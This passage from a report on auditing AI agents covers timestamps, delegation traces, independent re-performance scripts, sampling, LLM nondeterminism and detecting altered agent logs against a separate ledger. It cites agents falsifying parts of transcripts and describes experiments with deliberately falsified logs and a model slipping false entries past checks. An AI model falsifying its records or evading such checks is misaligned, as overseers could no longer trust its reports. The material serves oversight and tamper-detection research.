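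The rule also required firms to synchronise their clocks and to record times in milliseconds or finer units, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. In 2016 the SEC approved cutting the permitted clock error from one second to 50 milliseconds, according to Markets Media's *SEC Tightens Clock-Sync Mandate*. Two clocks can each be 50 milliseconds wrong in opposite directions, so if events at two firms are recorded less than 100 milliseconds apart, the times alone don't show which came first. Exchanges had to stay within 100 microseconds of official time. In WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*, people involved in the project doubted that the limits were strict enough.

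The audit trail has cost far more than the SEC expected. Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life* puts the 2016 estimate at $55.8 million a year and the actual figure at over $248 million by 2025. In March the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to delete data older than three years and to stop producing interim links between the stages of an order unless a regulator asks for them. In November the SEC (2026) proposed to replace Rule 613 and control the system directly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the clock and timestamp requirements would continue. Few operators of AI agents need a system of this size, but the March changes show that old records and the links between events are at risk when an audit trail gets expensive.

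### Agents that delegate to other agents

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), the September version of the draft design described earlier, uses a flight booking to show why each company's log is insufficient on its own. A traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To find out which of the three agents made the mistake, the traveller has to follow the request through all of them.

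Their design gives every record a trace identifier, which is the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier, which names the event immediately before it. Participants pass both identifiers on with their requests. The draft proposes four types of record:

- **Interaction records** contain prompts, answers and approvals.
- **Action records** contain calls to tools and services, at the point where they took effect.
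- **Delegation records** state who gave authority to whom, for what and until when.
- **Authorisation transition records** contain each change in what an agent may do, with the cause.

If the refund agent hands payments to a sub-agent (an agent that another agent calls), the auditor can start from a payment and follow the parent identifiers back through the delegation to the customer's message. The authorisation records, read in order, show what the sub-agent was allowed to do when it made the payment.

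The sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft are meant only to illustrate the format, but they are useful for practising how to rebuild a sequence. All of them have the same trace identifier. At 10:00 an agent creates a calendar entry, using permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01 it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02 the user's approval changes the permissions from reading the calendar to reading and writing. In a real log, an auditor would question two of these events. The agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the approval, and it passed on a permission to send email that none of the samples shows it holding. A wrong clock or an earlier permission that had since expired could explain the calendar entry. The auditor would look for a missing record before reporting a breach.

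Passing identifiers between companies reduces privacy, because outside services can see from the trace roughly how large a job is and who took part in it. The draft therefore discusses replacing the chain of participants with an opaque code at a company's boundary. The auditor would then need that company to identify the participants behind the code, or the timeline would stop at the boundary.

The design has no official status yet. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind asked the IETF for a session on the subject, but the IETF declined the request in July 2026.

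### What current agents record, and what auditors can recover

According to *Auditable Agents*, which first appeared in April 2026, the traces of current agent systems rarely represent retries, approvals and handovers between agents as identifiable phases. Its survey of six well-known open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, gives only indirect evidence about this. A scanning program examined the code, reported 617 security problems and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without checking it.

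Nian and colleagues argue that software with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That seems reasonable, but the scan did not measure whether anyone could rebuild a run from the projects' logs. Only 134 of the findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version of the program on another system, OpenClaw, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms, mostly because the program had flagged deliberate design choices. The figure of 617 is therefore better evidence that problems are common than of how many there are.

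Aegis, the program that intercepts each tool call before execution, logs whether it allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person's approval. It logs the approval as a separate event. An auditor of R-4 would want this record because the decision is logged before the payment. At the median delay given earlier, Aegis would add about 1.7 seconds to a run with 200 tool calls. It delayed 99% of calls by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It recorded the agent that made each call, but not the full chain of agents that had delegated the task.

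The third group of results concerns missing logs. Suppose several agents write a report together, someone copies the text into an email, and the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to find out which agent wrote which part. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of one) using a list of probabilities. The method gives each agent a secret key that shifts these probabilities slightly, leaving a pattern in the agent's text. An auditor who holds all the keys scores each stretch of text against every agent's pattern and looks for the points where the best match changes.

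With groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two general-purpose language models working from the text alone assigned less than 33% correctly. Older marking schemes, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74–84%, so much of the benefit comes from marking the text at all. The new method's advantage was clearer in recovering which agent's passage followed which.

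A harder test was to identify, from the transcript of a failed task, which agent was responsible for the failure. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three ways of searching the transcript.

| Condition of the transcript | Without the hidden signal | With the hidden signal |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries between turns corrupted | 25–34% | 35–37% |

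With the names removed, the signal raised the result from almost nothing to nearly a quarter. That might help an investigator decide where to look first, but it is much too low to support a finding against anyone. Even with intact transcripts, the best search identified the wrong agent almost half the time, so a complete record of who wrote what doesn't establish who was at fault.

The method works only if the operator built the signal into the agents beforehand and the agents used it honestly. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the experiments did not test deliberate forgery or removal. The method recovers the order of passages in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked. An auditor could not use it to date a refund or find a missing approval, because those events may leave no trace in the text.

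## How do the auditor's own scripts retest the decisions?

With approvals and payments on one timeline, the auditor can reapply R-4 to each refund and compare the result with what the agent did. Auditors call this re-performance. A short script can do it because R-4 depends only on amounts, times and approvals. The agent's decision to grant a refund is harder to repeat because it came from an AI model that may not produce the same answer twice.

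### What makes a script independent

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, defines re-performance as the independent execution of procedures or controls that the company's staff originally carried out. For a script, independence means that the audited party neither wrote nor can change three parts:

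- the parser
- the filters, which choose the rows to test
- the coded rules, which turn the policy into comparisons.

The result can be wrong if even one part of the script depends on the vendor or the retailer. A vendor's parser might silently skip lines with an unusual character. A filter copied from the vendor's dashboard might leave out retries. If the script reads the 200-euro limit from the retailer's settings file, the retailer can hide breaches by raising the limit to 500. The script should also run on the auditor's machine, since anyone who controls the machine can change the script.

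The auditor and the vendor may both write in Python and use the same public library to read dates. This alone doesn't rule out independence, because the vendor can't adapt the language or the library to hide its own breaches, and thousands of unrelated users would run into most serious errors. But if the vendor publishes a library for reading its own logs, the auditor can use it to compare results but shouldn't build the test on it, even if anyone can inspect the code.

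A spreadsheet can also be the audited party's tool. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) excludes plain spreadsheet software from its definition of an audit tool, but includes a spreadsheet that someone has built to filter or analyse data. If the retailer sends a workbook with formulas that already mark each refund as compliant, the auditor sees only the results of the retailer's own test.

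### Four established methods

Auditors developed several computer-assisted methods long before AI agents. They differ in how much the auditor needs from the vendor.

| Method | What the auditor does for R-4 | What the auditor needs from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Sends invented refund requests through the system and checks whether it asks for approval | A working copy of the system, set up as in service |
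| Embedded audit module | Has code inside the harness copy every large refund to the auditor as it happens | Installation beforehand, and no interference afterwards |
| General audit software | Loads the records into a commercial program and sorts, joins and totals them | The raw records and a description of the fields |
| Parallel simulation | Codes R-4 afresh, runs it on the real inputs and compares the results with the real decisions | The raw records and a description of the fields |

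Test data can show how the system handles rare cases, such as a refund of exactly 200 euros, that may not occur in a given month. But the results apply only to the system on the day of the test, and the vendor could supply a copy that behaves better than the live one. Testing the live system avoids the problem of a misleading copy, but the auditor then has to keep invented refunds from moving real money.

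An embedded module can capture events that the log or a later export would omit. But the vendor can break it more easily than any other method, even by accident, because any update to the harness may disable it. The module also captures only events that happen after it is installed, so an auditor who arrives in June can't use it to retest decisions from May.

General audit software and parallel simulation both work from a copy of the records, so they suit an audit after the fact. The two overlap, since an auditor can write the simulation inside a commercial package. Parallel simulation is the better test of R-4 because it computes a separate result for every refund. If the harness uses only the individual payment to determine whether approval is needed, and the auditor's script uses the order's total, their results will differ for every split refund.

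### R-4 as a script

The auditable claim applies R-4 to the total refunded on one order. In pseudocode, which describes a program without following the grammar of any particular language, the test is:

```
load every paid refund on each order that had a refund in May
for each order:
    total = 0
    for each refund on the order, oldest first:
        total = total + refund.cents
        if refund.date is not in May, or total <= 20000:
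            result = NOT APPLICABLE
            go to the next refund
        candidates = approvals where
            approval.order = refund.order
            and approval.approver is a person
            and approval.cents >= total
        if some candidate.latest < refund.earliest:
            result = COMPLIED
        else if some candidate.earliest < refund.latest,
             or the approval log has a gap between request and payment:
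            result = UNDECIDABLE
        else:
            result = BREACH
```

"Earliest" and "latest" are the bounds on when an event could have happened, after the auditor has corrected the clocks. The script loads earlier refunds on the same orders because a refund of 170 euros on 30 April counts towards the total when the agent refunds another 170 on 2 May. It works in whole cents because most programming languages calculate 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3, and a similar error could push a total of exactly 200 euros over the limit.

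Four invented orders give the four results:

| Order | Payments | Approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55102 | 340 euros at 10:16 | 340 euros at 10:14 | Complied |
| 55117 | 170 euros at 11:02, 170 euros at 11:09 | None | Not applicable to the first payment, breach on the second |
| 55130 | 200 euros at 12:40 | None | Not applicable |
| 55141 | 260 euros at 14:20 | None found, but the approval log has a gap from 14:00 to 15:00 | Undecidable |

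The script includes choices that the text of R-4 doesn't specify. For example, it requires the approval to cover the order's whole total, so an employee's approval of only the second 170 euros on order 55117 would not have been enough. A reasonable person could choose otherwise. The auditor and the retailer should agree on such choices along with the rest of the claim, before anyone runs the script.

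### Checking the script

The auditor's script can also be wrong, and a script that wrongly drops rows often produces results that look clean. Comparing row counts and totals catches many such errors. If the table contains 14,000 paid refunds worth 1.1 million euros, the script's four categories must add up to the same number and amount. A join that matches one payment to two approvals often shows up in this comparison as an extra row.

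Counts don't reveal a wrong comparison, so the auditor also seeds errors by planting invented refunds with known answers in a copy of the data. The planted refunds should include ones of 200.00 and 200.01 euros, a late approval, an approval for too small an amount, and a split refund that crosses the end of a month. The script must find every planted breach and must not flag planted refunds that look suspicious but comply. The auditor can also break the script on purpose, for example by changing "more than 200" to "200 or more". If the results for the planted refunds stay the same, none of them tests the limit.

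The person who wrote the script tends to plant only the errors they thought of while writing it. A second analyst can help by coding R-4 from the agreed text without seeing the first script. The two analysts should compare their results refund by refund, because two scripts can each flag 12 refunds as breaches without flagging the same 12.

If the auditor publishes the code, or at least gives it to the retailer with the results, the retailer can rerun it and point to any line it thinks is wrong. The audit stays independent because the retailer can read the script but can't change the version the auditor ran, and the auditor can record that version's fingerprint. A retailer might use the code to avoid detection next time, for instance by splitting refunds across several orders, but anyone who knows the policy could already think of that.

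### Records that the company supplies

A correct script gives wrong answers if someone has changed its input. Paragraph .10 of *AS 1105* requires an auditor who uses information the company produced, such as an agent's log, to test its accuracy and completeness or test the company's controls over them. The auditor must also judge whether the information is detailed enough.

Paragraph .10A, which is newer, covers electronic information that the company received from outside and passed to the auditor, such as the payment processor's list if the retailer forwards it. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must also test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should have prevented this.

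The PCAOB adopted the paragraph on 12 June 2024 and the SEC approved it that August. It applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so the accounts for calendar year 2026 are among the first it covers. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), a US industry body, argued in its *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) that the requirement was too unclear to carry out.

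The regulator kept the date but said in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) that it would not penalise auditors who skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information enough to make it unreliable. The paragraph is now in force. The November 2026 version of PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project to amend *AS 1105*, though the staff plan guidance on how companies and auditors use what the page calls "super intelligence".

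These rules apply to auditors of financial statements, not to someone who checks a refund agent. They are still a useful minimum, but the exemption is a poor fit for a disputed log, because the auditor would be judging the risk of modification largely from the company's account of its own process, and comparing a forwarded list with a copy direct from the processor takes little work. The 2024 amendments also concern the data more than the software, and according to the SEC notice, they don't address how audit firms evaluate whether their tools are appropriate.

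### Every decision or a sample

Once the script works, testing every refund takes hardly more work than testing a hundred. The PCAOB lists effective automation as one situation in which an auditor might examine every item. According to the SEC notice, the PCAOB's research found that auditors sometimes analyse all the transactions in an account, most often in areas such as revenue, inventory and journal entries, though the practice varies between firms and even between audits at the same firm.

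A full test covers every recorded refund, but a person still has to judge whether a customer's message gave an acceptable reason for the refund. If there are 14,000 messages, that person will read a sample.

To work out the sample size, suppose that at least 1% of all the refunds had no acceptable reason. The chance that one randomly chosen refund is acceptable is then at most 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them all are is at most 0.99^n. The auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5%:

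0.99^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

The sample therefore needs 299 refunds. If the reader finds no exception among them, the auditor has 95% confidence that the exception rate is below 1%, as in the earlier example of 300 clean refunds. The same calculation gives other sizes:

| Rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random cases needed, all without an exception |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
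| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A useful approximation is 3 divided by the rate. The formula assumes a very large population. If there are only 1,000 refunds, finding no exceptions in a sample of 258 is enough to rule out ten or more in total, because each refund the auditor reads leaves fewer unread.

If the reader finds one exception among the 299, the auditor can say only that the rate is below about 1.6%. The auditor can't keep reading refunds until the percentage looks better, unless the plan allowed for it, because the formula assumes a fixed sample size. To allow for one exception and still rule out a rate of 1% or more, the auditor should have planned to read 473 refunds.

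The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every exception. A reader who misses half of them can rule out only rates of about 2% or more. The sample must also be random. Reading all 40 refunds that the agent paid after a retry may be a very good way to find problems, but under *AS 1105* the auditor can't project the result onto the other refunds.

### When separate programs make the same mistake

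Programs written separately by two people seem very unlikely to both be wrong about the same refund. Engineers relied on similar reasoning in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

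Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, that would have happened on only about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

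About half of the faults found appeared in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

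Knight and Leveson tested only one small problem, and they concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it.

A recent replication supports the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 combinations of harness, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected.

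Using different languages didn't stop programs from sharing failures. Of 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a given circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

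Agreement between the auditor's script and the vendor's is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Both programmers may apply R-4 to each payment separately because that is the obvious reading. Using Rust instead of Python won't help if the Rust program applies the rule the same way. Shared mistakes are most likely in difficult cases, such as split refunds, values exactly at a limit and the hour when the clocks change, so the auditor should concentrate the seeded errors there. It also helps if someone who handles refunds and hasn't seen either script writes some of the test cases.

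A clearer specification would prevent some shared mistakes but not all. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared mistakes they found came from the specification, but Ron and colleagues found an ambiguity in how the specification defined a comparison of angles.

Separate scripts are still worth writing. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests. An auditor can do better than a majority vote by investigating each disagreement.

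The choice of model matters if AI writes the second script. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from twelve mostly small or older models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than would be expected by chance, and on edge cases 71.8% did. A majority vote of three programs from different models added 44% of the reliability it would have added if their failures were independent. For three programs from the same model, the share was 27%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so an auditor gains little by asking the same model for a second script in different words.

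### Rerunning a model's decision

R-4 doesn't determine whether the agent should have refunded order 55102 at all. A model made that decision, and to repeat it the auditor needs records that a refund log may not contain:

- the exact model version and, if the operator ran the model itself, a fingerprint of its weights (the learned numbers) and the precision at which the operator stored them
- the full input, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the result of every tool call
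- the settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and the random seed
- the version of the software that ran the model, and the type of chip
- the raw output, before the harness turned it into a tool request.

During the rerun, the auditor should feed the model the recorded tool results and disconnect the real tools. The order database will have changed since May, and a live payment tool could refund the customer a second time.

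Even with all of these records, the rerun may give a different answer. This can happen even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the token with the highest score, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions affects the rounding. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference this small can change which one the model picks.

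Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the changes in the order of the additions to batch size, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of this batch varies with the load. Because batch size can change the order, the refund agent's output may depend on how many other customers were using the same model at that moment. Many engineers had blamed the chip, which does thousands of calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time, but the AI company found that repeating the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results.

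Batching probably isn't the only cause. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which outputs differed even with a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. It also points to the hardware and the low-level software. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that differences in a single token are rare, but after one occurs, the rest of the output tends to diverge because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Many such differences would change only the wording of a reply to a customer, but some could change the decision itself, such as from "pay" to "ask for a receipt".

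### Reproducible and verifiable outputs

An operator can prevent most of these differences by preparing in advance. The Thinking Machines researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch. According to a summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs with the standard software and 1,000 identical outputs with the new version, which ran more slowly.

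*LLM-42* describes a server that generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in a fixed order and goes back whenever a token doesn't match. Reproducing an output on a different type of chip is a separate problem. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents ReproFuse, a method that removes all differences between runs on the same type of chip, and separately measures differences between three Nvidia chips. The auditor therefore needs to know which chip the operator used. If the operator installed one of these methods in June, it can't make the May outputs reproducible.

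An auditor can sometimes check a decision without reproducing it exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares an output token by token with a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random seed. With the seed fixed, a correctly run model's tokens can vary very little, so the method can distinguish small rounding differences from a changed model. For example, it can detect that a provider secretly ran a cheaper version with its weights rounded to 4 bits. Within 300 tokens, it separated such outputs from correct ones with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen altered output was scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one more than 99.9% of the time. A refund decision may be much shorter than 300 tokens, in which case the auditor would have to combine several.

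This test requires the seed and a trusted copy of the model. It can show that the recorded text probably came from the stated model, but not that the refund was justified.

If the operator didn't save the seed, the auditor can rerun the decision many times and count the answers. If the log records a refund and the model grants it in 95 of 100 reruns, the result is consistent with the log. If the model grants it in none of 299 reruns, the sampling calculation above gives 95% confidence that it would grant the refund less than 1% of the time under those conditions. An agent that makes thousands of decisions will sometimes make an unlikely one, so this result would justify investigating the entry but wouldn't prove that someone falsified it.

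All of these reruns become impossible when a provider withdraws a hosted model, because customers only use it over the internet and don't have the weights. The auditor can no longer check whether the recorded output could have come from that model, or whether the model would have refused the refund if the customer had written in another language. Running the successor on the same input only shows what the successor would do. An auditor who learns that a withdrawal is coming should rerun the important cases beforehand and save the results, or ask the provider to keep the old version available until the audit ends. An operator that uses a model with downloadable weights can keep its own copy. The R-4 script would still work after a withdrawal, because it doesn't need the model.

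## Can anyone tell from a log alone whether it is true?

The R-4 script can't detect a refund the harness left out of the agent's log or an amount it recorded falsely, and someone who reads the log closely usually can't either. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with programming agents. The best reader noticed about half of the alterations in a set of logs. A mechanical comparison with a second record that the harness did not write found almost all of them.

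### What harnesses keep at present

Dai and colleagues searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenHands, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They found none. Only three frameworks kept a log that their software adds to without changing earlier entries. One of those logs had a checksum, but the framework that wrote the entries also computed the checksum.

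A language model did the search and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work, also found no such record, and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts. Human annotators checked some of the survey's other findings and agreed with 26 of 33. That was just below the 80% the researchers had required in advance, so they based no claims on those findings. The annotators did not check the finding about outside records, so it rests on the two models' quotations from the code. The survey also covers only software with public source code, which excludes Claude Code, and four of the projects were nearly dormant. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes its own recording system, describes a similar gap in other frameworks, such as AIOS and LangGraph.

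A framework could easily add a hash chain, so Dai and colleagues tested whether one would help. They added a chain to the log of the programming agent aider, then made aider write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, saying that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 logs, because it protects entries only after aider has written them.

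### Tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs

SWE-agent, a widely used open-source programming agent, produced incomplete logs without anyone tampering with them. It accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. The log continues with the model's next attempt and shows no sign that anything is missing.

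In 28 runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and the logs for 19 of those runs were missing a total of 37 calls. The model had sent 21 of the missing calls together with others, and another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining two.

A refused call probably changes nothing, but an auditor may need to see the failed attempt to judge the one that succeeded, as with the rewritten email that Nian and colleagues describe.

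Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. Nothing in a log showed whether it was one of the 33, and the researchers discovered the missing calls only because they had kept a second record.

SWE-agent's omissions came from its design, but agents can also falsify records deliberately. METR (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, agents successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

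### How well people and models read a log

The main experiment used five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. Each harness ran fourteen programming tasks twice, with a seven-minute limit per run. Eight tasks used small artificial projects to reproduce faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. The first 140 runs used Claude Sonnet 5, another 140 used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 84 runs on three of the harnesses used GPT-5.5.

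Three AI models then read the logs of the first 140 runs, one at a time. With each log, they also got the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code by the end of it, both produced by the researchers' software. They had to describe the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, say whether the agent had fixed it, and judge whether anyone had altered the log. Human volunteers repeated parts of this task.

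The models also had to quote the passages they based their answers on. A program located each quotation and labelled its source as the agent describing its own work, the harness recording a tool's output, or a party outside the harness. Dai and colleagues call a quotation corroborated if it comes from any source other than the agent. This standard is lenient because it accepts tool output that only the harness recorded.

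To study alterations, the researchers copied 115 logs and, in each copy, removed one entry, changed one (for example, from a failed test to a passed one) or added one for an event that never happened. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance. The results therefore apply to careful alterations, and readers would probably catch clumsier ones more often.

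| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault from the log | 91% | 74% | 81% | 11 of 14 tasks |
| Named the fault from the final code alone | 17% | 14% | 3% | Not tested |
| Quotations the reader called corroborated | 87% | 96% | 94% | Not tested |
| Quotations that were corroborated | 69% | 41% | 48% | Not tested |
| Altered logs called altered | 49% | 85% | 49% | 37% |
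| Unaltered logs called altered | 5% | 42% | 20% | 10% |

The logs clearly helped in finding the fault, but the percentages may be too high, because other AI models graded the answers and volunteers who regraded a sample were stricter.

The readers were much worse at judging what evidence supported their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated nearly all of its quotations as having support beyond the agent's own words, but fewer than half did. Between 4% and 15% of each model's quotations did not appear in the material. Only 16% to 22% came from outside the harness, all from the two items that the researchers had supplied, which show the code before and after the run but not what the agent did in between. Dai and colleagues predicted that Claude Sonnet 5 would overrate its evidence by at least 10 percentage points on the GPT-5.5 runs too, and the gap was 30 points.

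Gemini 3.1 Pro identified more of the altered logs than any other model, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered ones, so its high score partly reflects a tendency to answer "altered". Claude Sonnet 5 was better at telling the two apart. Even so, if 10 logs in 1,000 were false, an auditor who investigated every log flagged at Sonnet's error rates would find about 5 of the false ones, miss the other half, and investigate about 52 true ones.

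Omissions were especially hard to find. Dai and colleagues asked two of the models directly whether each of aider's logs was a faithful account. Claude Sonnet 5 labeled 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 honest logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro labeled more honest logs unfaithful (11 of 14) than logs with a missing reply (8 of 14).

The added sentence about passing tests was easier to catch because the log contained no output from those tests. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged it in all 14 logs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude Sonnet 5 quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times. An auditor who uses any reader should therefore ask it directly whether the log is true.

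Newer models may well detect more inconsistencies than these did, but they can't detect an omission that doesn't change the rest of the log. This is why Zhao's proof requires evidence from outside the log.

### A second record at two points

Every harness must contact the model to get a decision and then act on its environment to carry it out. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these points. The first sat between the harness and the model and logged every request and reply. The second logged every process the harness started and every file it changed. Both wrote to a ledger that the harness could not edit, and a public service timestamped the ledger's latest fingerprint. For the refund agent, the first recorder would capture the model's request to pay 340 euros, and the second would need to capture the call to the payment processor.

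The comparison of log and ledger works as follows:

1. Split the log into units, each consisting of one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call or the output of one tool.
2. Start from the ledger and look for each unit in the log. If a unit is missing there, the harness left it out.
3. Start from the log and look for each unit in the ledger. If a unit is missing there, someone added or changed it. Dai and colleagues call this the reverse check.
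4. Ignore text that the harness has a legitimate reason to write itself, according to a list of exemptions.

The rules for splitting the log took 15 to 26 lines of code per format. The exemptions depend on where a unit appears in the log, never on its wording, because a forger could imitate the wording.

A program does the comparison because just giving the AI readers access to the ledger barely changed how often they named the fault. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was again the agent's own words. Dai and colleagues did not test whether the readers would have found more alterations with the ledger.

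Both recorders are necessary because a harness might give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. The researchers built a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the log. The recorded model traffic therefore contained the same false results as the log, and comparing the two could not expose them. The other recorder had saved the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded. Checking these codes exposed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

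### Detection and false alarms

The comparison found every missing reply and every added sentence in aider's 28 false logs. In a harder test, Dai and colleagues applied it to logs they had not used when writing the rules, and gave the program only one log at a time, as in a real audit.

| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs that the reverse check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the original exemptions, 1 with those added later |
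| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The check caught 43 of the 44 omissions, all 28 changed entries and 38 of the 43 added ones, 109 in total. With the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, it also flagged almost a third of the unaltered logs. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness logs the last tool output when a run ends but doesn't send it back to the model, so the model traffic doesn't contain it. After reading these logs, the researchers widened the exemptions, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to one. Because they wrote the new exemptions to fit these logs, this result doesn't show how well the exemptions would work on others.

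The GPT-5.5 test removed this doubt because the researchers had committed all the rules and exemptions before the first run. None of the 84 unaltered logs triggered the reverse check. The check for omissions correctly reported missing content in 15 of them, where SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

Rules that were too loose could also have produced zero false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs from the two tests with the ledger of a different run, and the reverse check flagged every one.

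None of the 84 logs produced a false alarm, so by the sampling formula used earlier, the false-alarm rate is below about 3.5% with 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks. Even at a rate of 1%, an operator with 10,000 runs a month would have to investigate about 100 false alarms each month.

A model that knew the rules got some false entries past the checks at first, but none after a small repair.

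The researchers ran the recorders themselves, so they were both the operator and the testers. A dishonest operator with that control could rewrite the ledger to match a false log. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, though, the model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. The two checks gave the same findings whether they used the ledger or the provider's copies.

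An auditor could use such copies as an independent record of the model traffic, but might not always get them. For the two harnesses in the last row of the table, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, though all 426 matched. Dai and colleagues retrieved the 708 copies within 24 hours, so their test doesn't show that a provider would still have them months later. If the provider also built the agent, its copies aren't independent in an audit of that company.

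The experiment covered only programming tasks of up to seven minutes, but current agents can work for hours or days. Longer runs involve more interruptions, summaries and restarts, any of which might require new exemptions. The method should also work for a refund agent, which must likewise contact a model and use tools, but nobody has measured the error rates for that use.

### 10,000 refunds and 10,012 payments

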